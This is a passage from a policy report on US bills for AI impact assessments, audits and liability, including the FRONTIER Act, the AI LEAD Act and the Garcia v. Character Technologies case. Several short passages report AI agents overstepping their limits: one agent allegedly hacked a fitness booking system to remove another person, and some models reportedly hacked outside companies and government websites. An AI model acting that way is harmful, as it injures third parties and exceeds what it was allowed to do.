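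Conaway and Murphy introduced their bill one day after the Ways and Means markup of H.R. 3514. Senators could still add their bill's physician review provision to H.R. 3514, which had 71 Senate cosponsors in July, but the House would then have to vote again before January.

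## Impact assessments and audits

To avoid the gaps that sector-specific bills leave, two Democratic bills would make companies study how their software affects people in lending, hiring, housing, health care and other fields. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require impact assessments, in which a company documents the harms its system may cause and the steps it has taken to reduce them. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would add an independent audit whenever harm is plausible, in which someone outside the company examines the system against a stated standard. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act has more detailed audit rules than either bill, but they address catastrophic risks from a few large AI developers and would miss most consumer harms.

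### How an assessment differs from an audit

A company's own staff can see all of its data and change a product before anyone uses it, but they may play down a problem that would delay a launch or invite a lawsuit. An outside auditor has less reason to play down problems but can examine only what the company or the law makes available.

| | Impact assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The company's staff, or consultants they direct | Someone with no stake in the company |
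| What data they see | Whatever the company holds | What the law or a contract lets them see |
| Standard | Usually a list of topics to cover | A stated test, such as a legal rule or the company's published policy |
| Who reads the result | The company, and sometimes a regulator | The company, and often a regulator or the public |
| What follows a bad result | Often a duty to try to fix the problem | Depends on the law: a required fix, bad publicity, a lawsuit or nothing |

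Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but no equally accepted rules define a fair loan model. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same model. The last row of the table matters even more, because neither an assessment nor an audit protects anyone if the company can file the report and change nothing.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

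Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York have introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, according to EPIC (2025), which endorsed the latest one. The 2019 version would have let companies decide whether to publish their assessments. By 2023, the bill would have required them to send summaries to the FTC, according to AGORA's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, and the current bill (S. 2164 and H.R. 5511) keeps that requirement.

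The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) applies to decisions that significantly affect a person's life in areas such as education, employment, utilities, finance, health care, housing and legal services. It defines an automated decision system as any software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision, so a simple scoring formula could qualify whether or not it counts as AI.

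A company that makes such decisions would have to comply if it had, for example, $50 million in average annual receipts or $250 million in equity value, according to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. The bill could also cover a company that holds data on enough people. Many lenders and employers buy their software, so the bill sets a lower threshold for suppliers. A firm that builds systems for the larger companies would be covered if it had more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5511*.

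The assessment has about a dozen parts. A lender, for instance, would have to:

- describe the process that the software replaces and that process's known faults;
- test the software before launch and in actual use, and explain any difference;
- compare its performance for people of different races, sexes, ages, incomes and other traits;
- record where its data came from and how well they represent the applicants;
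- examine whether applicants receive notice, can opt out and can contest a decision;
- identify likely harms and justify any that it leaves in place.

The lender would also have to consult people outside the company, such as advocates for affected groups, where possible. It would send the FTC a summary before launching a new system and every year afterward. Each summary would list any requirements the lender found infeasible and explain why, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*. The FTC would publish an annual report and a searchable public repository, where consumers could learn which companies use such software and how to challenge a decision.

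The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, and the FTC would gain a Bureau of Technology to help, according to Congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. The bureau would be important because the FTC could receive thousands of technical reports that few of its lawyers could judge.

When an assessment reveals a likely serious harm, the bill requires the company only to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it. The bill does not expressly require the company to stop using the software if the attempt fails, and it contains no ban on discrimination. Color Of Change, a civil rights group, therefore claims too much when it argues, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, that the bill would stop software from discriminating against Black people in jobs, loans and prices.

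Companies would have to complete each part of the assessment only "to the extent possible." That exception is realistic, since a lender may be unable to get information from its supplier, but a company could also use it as an excuse to skip the hardest questions. The bill appears to rely on the FTC's usual jurisdiction, in which case it would cover an online lender but not a bank.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, companies might have no duties until the end of 2030.

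### The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) starts by prohibiting developers and users of covered algorithms from discriminating or causing a "disparate impact," which generally means hurting one group more than another without adequate justification, even unintentionally. The ban would apply to credit, employment, housing, insurance, health care, policing, elections and government benefits, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6356*.

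Before releasing or using an algorithm, a company would have to briefly evaluate whether harm is plausible. If it is, the company would have to hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation. The auditor would examine the algorithm's design, training, testing, and potential for harm, according to MeriTalk. Companies that use the algorithm would then check for harm every year and bring in an auditor if they found that harm had occurred or was likely. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023) had proposed the same sequence of a short evaluation followed by an outside audit in a model bill.

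The company itself decides whether harm is plausible and could avoid the audit by deciding that it is not, but the bill's definition of harm makes that difficult. The definition, as quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, covers any adverse effect that is more than trivial and is based on a protected characteristic, involves force or coercion, or infringes a constitutional right. A lender could hardly claim that its model could not plausibly affect one racial group more than another. Most models that make important decisions about people would probably need an audit.

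The definition, like existing civil rights law, might not cover insurance software that wrongly rejects claims from all patients alike. The Algorithmic Accountability Act covers any likely material harm to consumers, so it would require an assessment of that software.

According to AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, the FTC and the states could enforce the bill, and individuals could sue under it. The right to sue would make enforcement of the ban depend less on the FTC's priorities. An audit report that identified a problem could also become evidence in a lawsuit against a company that ignored the problem. Companies would then have more reason to fix problems, but also more reason to hire auditors who write cautiously.

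### One loan model, two groups

Suppose an online lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants (60%) and 210 of 500 Black applicants (42%). Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.70.

Federal guidelines for employers, adopted in 1978, treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning of possible discrimination. Analysts often use this "four-fifths rule" as a rough guide in other fields, though it is not a legal limit on lenders. The lender would have reached 0.80 by approving 240 Black applicants, 30 more than it did.

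A gap this large among 1,500 applicants is very unlikely to be chance. If each group had only ten applicants, six approvals against four would give a ratio of 0.67 from a difference of just two people.

The ratio does not prove that the lender broke the law. The Black applicants may have had lower incomes or larger debts on average, possibly because of earlier discrimination by others. An auditor would therefore compare applicants with similar finances and check whether the model predicts repayment equally well for both groups.

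The auditor would also look for a fairer model that works as well. Suppose the lender stops using how long applicants have lived at their current address. The model now approves 250 Black applicants and still approves 600 white applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.83, and the share of unpaid loans barely changes. The lender would then struggle to justify the original model.

A high ratio does not prove that a model is fair either. If another lender approved 99% of white applicants and 95% of Black applicants, its ratio would be 0.96, but it would reject Black applicants five times as often. Approval rates also do not reflect the interest rates that successful applicants pay, or the people who never saw the lender's advertisements.

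The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make the lender record the 0.70 ratio or a similar comparison, try to reduce the harm and send a summary to the FTC. The AI Civil Rights Act would require an outside audit and would let a rejected applicant sue and cite the fairer model.

Getting data on race would be a practical problem under both bills, because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about it outside mortgage lending. The lender would have to estimate race, perhaps from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates could hide or exaggerate a racial gap. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to document any such method and would let them cite missing demographic data as a reason for not completing a test.

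### How privacy bills gained and lost these duties

Assessment duties have come closest to passing as part of general privacy bills. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate, and required those with the most data to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year and send the results to the FTC. Republicans accepted these provisions as part of a bargain that would also have given businesses a national privacy standard. The full House never voted on the bill.

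In April 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's Republican chair, and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It again contained a civil rights section and duties to evaluate algorithms. A revised draft in June removed both, apparently to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups opposed the bill after this change, and House Republican leaders still disliked it. The committee canceled its June 27 markup shortly before it was due to begin.

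Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act three months later, on September 24. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* describes a bill that, like the current version, combines a discrimination ban, outside evaluations and private lawsuits.

The SECURE Data Act, the main House Republican privacy bill of 2026, does not restore the civil rights section. Supporters of algorithm assessments must therefore rely on separate bills, which do not offer businesses anything in return, such as relief from differing state privacy laws.

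### What happened when governments required audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit that includes ratios like the one in the loan example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

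In early 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to explain why. The researchers called the absence of a report or notice "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether it is a violation.

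The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and reached a similar conclusion with better access. The city's consumer agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, and staff misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline.

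A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected candidate may not know that software was involved, let alone that its audit was missing. The city's experience is strong evidence against letting companies decide privately whether a law applies to them and relying on complaints to enforce it, but weaker evidence against audits in general, since so few employers published one. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would use financial thresholds, which would give companies less discretion over whether they are covered, but a company would still have to decide whether its software makes a critical decision.

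Colorado's 2024 law would instead have required companies to assess high-risk AI systems every year and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost and to the uncertainty about what counted as reasonable. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new version, due to apply from 2027, drops the general duty to conduct impact assessments and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of unfavorable decisions. Colorado's experience suggests that such a duty is hard to keep in law, but it doesn't show how well the duty works because the original law never took effect.

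Audits have sometimes worked without a legal mandate. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft's product was wrong about 21% of the time for darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test the next year, its error rate for that group was below 2%, and the other two companies named in the first test had also improved. The researchers chose their own targets, used a clear measure and published the companies' names. In New York, by contrast, employers choose what is audited and can often avoid being named publicly.

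### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would create a uniform national standard for managing catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It concerns general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its audit duties apply only to companies with large revenues and AI budgets.

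A developer would need an annual audit if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans.

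Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

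As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has several rules to keep these examiners independent:

- For the annual audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- Licensed verifiers must report their sources of funding and demonstrate independence from the AI industry.
- Verifiers must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot demand changes first.
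- The department must revoke a verifier's license if its independence is compromised. It must also do so if a model the verifier approved proves inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a suitable fix.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Immunity may persuade more firms to enter a risky new business, but it removes one reason to be careful. GAO would report every year on whether the market was competitive and independent.

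In addition to the audits, the bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, within 72 hours. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also have to send the department regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

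These duties would do little for most of the people that consumer protection bills try to help. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do something on a short list, such as helping to build a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over two years, the deaths would not count because they would not arise from a single incident. The auditor would have no reason to examine a loan model that rejected qualified Black applicants, or a chatbot that posed as a therapist. An AI agent that defrauded people on its own could count, but only if a single incident exceeded the casualty or damage threshold.

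The bill's thresholds could also become outdated. The Commerce Department could raise them but not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Writing about an earlier draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." That is plausible for technical work that changes every few months, but it doesn't show that the verifiers would be independent.

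ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The bill does let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But an employee who knew that the company had misled its verifier might have no such incident to report.

### Objections to broader assessments and audits

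Businesses' first objection is cost, because a company may have to document its data, run tests, consult outsiders and pay an auditor for each system, even when a sector regulator already checks its decisions. The size thresholds in the Algorithmic Accountability Act partly address this objection, and the FTC would issue guidelines on which systems to assess first. But a supplier with $6 million in receipts could still have to do much of the same work as a national bank's software supplier. The total cost is hard to estimate because the FTC would write the detailed requirements later. Congress could reduce duplication by letting companies use assessments they had already completed for another agency.

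A company that picks and pays its own auditor creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract. The AI Civil Rights Act would require auditors to have no conflicts of interest, but barring them from owning shares in a client would not remove their incentive to keep that client.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggest a better solution. Factories there traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI audits, because fairness in a loan model is harder to measure than pollution.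 Still, an agency could assign AI auditors and collect the fees without changing much else in these bills.

The hardest objection to resolve is that the AI Civil Rights Act would make companies liable for discriminatory effects they did not intend, known as disparate impact. Critics argue that a lender could most easily avoid lawsuits by adjusting its approvals until the rates were similar across racial groups, which might mean treating individuals differently because of their race. President Trump took a similar view in April 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since moved to drop the disparate-impact test from its lending rules.

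Supporters can reply that federal law has long applied the test to employment and that the Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015. The Court also warned that a statistical gap alone is not enough to prove a violation. Under the test, a company can defend a practice that serves a legitimate need if no fairer alternative would work as well. In the loan example, removing one variable narrowed the gap without a quota.

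The supporters' case is stronger for software than for people. Emails or testimony may reveal a loan officer's prejudice, but a model has no motive to uncover, and its developers may never have thought about race. A law that banned only intentional discrimination would miss most of the harm a model can do. The critics' worry about quotas is reasonable, and Congress could address it by stating that a low ratio justifies an investigation but does not by itself establish liability.

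This disagreement is largely partisan, which helps explain why the two consumer bills have not moved. Clarke introduced H.R. 6356 with 21 cosponsors, according to GovInfo's *H.R. 6356 (IH)* (2025), and all of them are Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB5511* lists 31 sponsors for the House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, all Democrats. It shows no action in the year after the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act avoids the dispute over discrimination and has sponsors from both parties, but it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

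## The right to sue AI companies

Audits are meant to find faults in AI systems before they hurt someone. The prospect of paying damages after a lawsuit gives companies their own reason to look for those faults. No federal statute creates a general right to sue over harm from AI, so most injured users rely on state negligence and product liability law. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue, and several narrower bills would remove obstacles that keep such cases from reaching a jury.

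### What an injured user must prove

An injured user usually brings a negligence claim, a product liability claim or both. For negligence, the user must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable steps, and injured them as a result. For strict product liability, the user must show that the company sold a product, that a defect made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the company was careless.

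A chatbot may not count as a product under the law. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia lost their case against its publisher because a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. An AI company can argue that a chatbot's bad advice is not a product either.

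To prove a design defect, the user often has to identify a safer design the company could reasonably have adopted. That is difficult when the company keeps changing the model and several firms have contributed to it. But a court does not always need to know how a system works inside. Law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. In the same article, law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will be reluctant to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider the technology socially useful. Users would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

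Causation is often the hardest part of a suicide case. Many courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between earlier carelessness and a death, although there are exceptions. Product liability law also generally does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost their savings on a chatbot's investment advice might have no product claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

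Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, about eight months after her son's death. She also sued its two founders and Google, which she accused of contributing to the app's development. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that the company had designed chatbots to pass for real people and offered them to children without adequate safeguards or warnings.

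The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects songs and video games. Some precedent supported this argument, since courts in the 1980s and 1990s had rejected suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's music.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the decision as part of a recent move by courts toward treating AI systems as products.

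Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which expresses no idea, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that declares its love to a 14-year-old. That behavior is both a design choice and a series of words, so another judge could reasonably classify it either way.

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so Garcia would still have had to prove hers. But in January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case, along with suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlements may have given the families money and spared them a trial, but they created no precedent. No jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

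Axios reported that OpenAI faced a dozen suits by August 2026, including claims that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful deaths and mental distress. In response to a suit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI has said that Adam violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Those arguments concern causation and carelessness, the questions that Garcia's settlement left open.

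### Section 230, free speech and arbitration

Section 230, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating platforms as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Its wording suggests that it should not protect most chatbot output, because it does not cover material that a company is responsible for creating, even in part, and a company's own model composes each reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a 2023 Supreme Court argument, but the Court has not decided the question. A company can respond that its model learned from other people's writing and is answering a user's prompt. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a website but weak when it invents a therapist's license. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI has raised it as one of its defenses against the Raines.

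A company that raises both Section 230 and the First Amendment may contradict itself, because it argues under Section 230 that the words came from someone else but may want to claim them as its own expression under the First Amendment. Character Technologies avoided some of this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech. Even if courts accept that chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment would not defeat every claim, because it does not protect fraud and allows some defamation suits.

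An arbitration clause can end a court case before a judge considers either defense. Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, with no jury and often no class action. Federal law has required courts to enforce most of these clauses since 1925. Children can often cancel their contracts, but a family may have to litigate that point first. At the September 2025 Senate hearing on chatbots, one mother testified that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said those terms limited the company's liability to $100, which the company disputed.

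### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, would resolve the first issue in Garcia's case by defining every AI system as a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. Hawley asked why the law should treat AI differently from a defective toy car that injures a child, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

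A developer would be liable if it caused harm by:

- failing to take reasonable care in designing the system, which includes choosing its training data and testing it;
- failing to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings;
- breaking an express promise about the system;
- distributing the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, however careful the developer had been.

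Most of this is familiar law. The bill draws partly on a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would also make some defects easier to prove. A court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, much as in Lior's example of the red light. If a system violated a safety statute, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks that statute addresses. Other AI bills could therefore help plaintiffs even if they contained no right to sue. Complying with a safety statute would not by itself protect a company from liability.

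Someone who accuses a developer of careless design would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, but the bill does not expressly apply that requirement to the fourth ground, strict liability. The drafting should be clearer, because a plaintiff could argue that strict liability requires neither carelessness nor a safer alternative. If courts agreed, the most demanding standard for companies would also be the easiest to prove.

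The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so it would cover the user who lost their savings on a chatbot's advice. But its definition of an AI system is also very broad, covering software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to support decisions, which might include an ordinary spreadsheet. The two definitions could expose makers of conventional software to strict liability for their customers' financial losses. Congress could narrow the definition of AI without weakening the bill's protection against harm from chatbots.

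### When the developer or the deployer pays

The bill distinguishes developers, which design or substantially modify a system, from deployers, which use it or offer it to others. If a pharmacy licensed a chatbot from an AI company to answer customers' questions, the AI company would be the developer and the pharmacy the deployer. If the chatbot wrongly told a customer that two drugs were safe together, the customer could sue both companies.

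A pharmacy that had used the chatbot as the developer intended could ask the court to dismiss the claims against the pharmacy if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the pharmacy could be liable in its place and would have to try to recover the money from the developer. The pharmacy would be liable for its own conduct if it had intentionally misused the chatbot, or had changed the chatbot's purpose or design in a way the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably expected. These rules make it likely that someone can compensate the customer. They also give the pharmacy a reason to avoid small or foreign suppliers, even though the bill would require foreign developers to appoint a U.S. agent to receive lawsuits.

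Under the bill, individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue. The bill's headings also mention harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue does not clearly include them. Individuals could recover damages and legal fees. The U.S. attorney general could also seek civil penalties, although the bill specifies no amount.

People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, that period would not start before they turned 18. The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Families whose children died before the bill became law could sue under it, but companies would probably argue that it is unfair to judge them by a law that did not exist when they designed their products.

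The bill only partly removes the other barriers to a lawsuit. Its text does not mention Section 230, although several supporters present the bill as a way to avoid repeating that law's mistakes. It includes a finding that product liability does not restrict expression, but courts would decide the First Amendment question for themselves.

The bill also forbids terms of service that waive a user's rights or rule out "any forum or procedure," which seems aimed at arbitration clauses, though it does not mention arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause despite a statute that barred companies from making consumers waive their rights, because Congress had not clearly excluded arbitration. The AI LEAD Act's wording is more specific than that statute's, but naming arbitration would be safer.

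Other proposals do address Section 230. In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass a bill that would have denied its protection to generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would end Section 230 altogether after a set period, PYMNTS reported. The draft would also require AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Ending Section 230 would remove it as a barrier to AI cases, but it would also reopen the much larger dispute over social media.

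By contrast, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, as long as the developers publish key facts about the AI's design, PYMNTS reported. The professional, who can check the output, would bear more of the risk. The bill would not cover a teenager's use of a companion chatbot, where no professional checks the output.

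### Harm by AI agents

AI agents can harm people who have never used them. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person had not accepted any terms of service, so an arbitration clause should not prevent a lawsuit. But they would have to decide whether to sue the user, the model's developer, the company that built the agent or the firm that hosted it, and then show that the defendant owed a duty to a stranger.

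On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on such agents, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. Hawley argued that a company that recklessly makes a product should be held responsible for the damage it does, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

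Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that section 5 of the FTC Act and state injury law could already support civil cases. He warned that hacking laws may be harder to use because they require proof of intent, a standard Congress wrote for human offenders. Although he praised the flexibility of existing law, he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

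Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended requiring companies to preserve agents' written reasoning as a way to track what the agents do. These records could also help an injured person prove what went wrong.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at the hearing for civil and criminal liability. Roll Call's account suggests less Republican support. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, and most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel stayed closer to President Trump's position.

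By the next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said that his planned bill would hold companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known and serious risk, so it is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A developer that should have foreseen an attack but didn't might escape liability under that standard but not under the AI LEAD Act.

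On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to a news release republished by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that their agents cause. Unlike the Hawley-Murphy bill, the draft is not limited to hacking. Its focus on agents makes it narrower than the AI LEAD Act, which would cover any AI system and has detailed rules for deployers. The AI LEAD Act would also help third parties by letting people sue under strict liability even if they never bought the product.

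The White House has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the administration wants companies to face suits instead of new rules, and that experts doubt existing law covers agents acting on their own. Hawley and the White House therefore agree that courts should hold AI companies responsible, but disagree about how much Congress must do to make that possible.

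### Two measures for children harmed online

On November 16, 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill under which arbitration agreements made before a dispute would not apply when a minor is harmed online. Mollenkamp reported that they discussed it the next day at a hearing on Roblox, a gaming platform that has tried to send abuse victims' claims to arbitration. A 2022 law already lets victims of sexual assault and harassment avoid forced arbitration. Law professor Myriam Gilles testified that Roblox interprets that law to cover only completed physical assaults and to exclude platforms. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration does not reflect its safety record.

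The bill covers more than sexual exploitation, so it could help a family whose child was harmed by a companion chatbot, as long as its definition of online harm includes conversations with software. It would not help adults or create new liability for AI companies, and the family would still need a valid claim under another law. Together with the AI LEAD Act, it would give children a claim and a public court in which to bring it.

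Hawley and Durbin's other measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It would also penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material. Its terms match the senators' STOP CSAM Act, which the Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in 2025. In November the measure was part of the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the leaders of the Senate's version of the NDAA assemble.

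This measure would apply to AI products only in limited cases. It might cover a platform that recklessly let people use its image generator to make abusive pictures of a real child. It probably would not cover a chatbot that discussed sex with a teenager when no human abuser was involved, and a case like Garcia's would largely fall outside it.

### Lawsuits or detailed rules

The best argument for lawsuits is that they can deal with products that legislators did not foresee. The GUARD Act would ban children from using companion chatbots, so it must define them, and a company may redesign its product to avoid the definition. In a lawsuit, a jury can decide whether the company took reasonable care with whatever it built. Lawsuits also do not depend on the FTC's budget or its chairman's priorities.

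Critics answer that nobody knows what reasonable care requires until a court decides. Garcia's case partly supports them. It ended in a confidential settlement after about 15 months and one preliminary ruling, so other developers learned little about which safeguards would have been enough. LawAI, a research institute, told senators in an earlier statement that existing liability law would work well in some respects, but that courts might respond slowly and inconsistently, penalize the wrong parties and leave some victims without compensation. The AI LEAD Act would reduce the uncertainty by establishing that AI is a product, but juries would still decide what was reasonable and states could add stricter rules.

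The AI LEAD Act does not exempt small developers, and a startup could run out of money defending a case it would eventually have won. Insurance would help, but insurers may charge a lot for risks they cannot yet estimate. Exempting small companies would shift the cost to the people they injure. A better compromise might protect developers that follow a recognized safety standard, unless the plaintiff can show that the developer ignored a known danger. Companies that sell in the European Union must prepare for product liability claims anyway, because a new directive that treats software as a product applies there from December 9, 2026.

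Compensation does come too late to restore what Garcia lost, but companies may change their products because they expect to be sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines filed their suit, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to minors in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. Publicity and proposed legislation also put pressure on both companies, so these changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

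Lawsuits deter companies less when each person loses only a little. A lawyer is unlikely to take a case over a $40 subscription to a fake therapist, and arbitration clauses often prevent customers from suing as a group. The AI LEAD Act would cover legal fees but, unlike Representative Kevin Mullin's chatbot bill, would not guarantee a minimum award. Specific duties that a regulator can enforce are more useful against small losses, while lawsuits are better suited to serious injuries that rule-makers did not anticipate.

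### Where the liability bills stand

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
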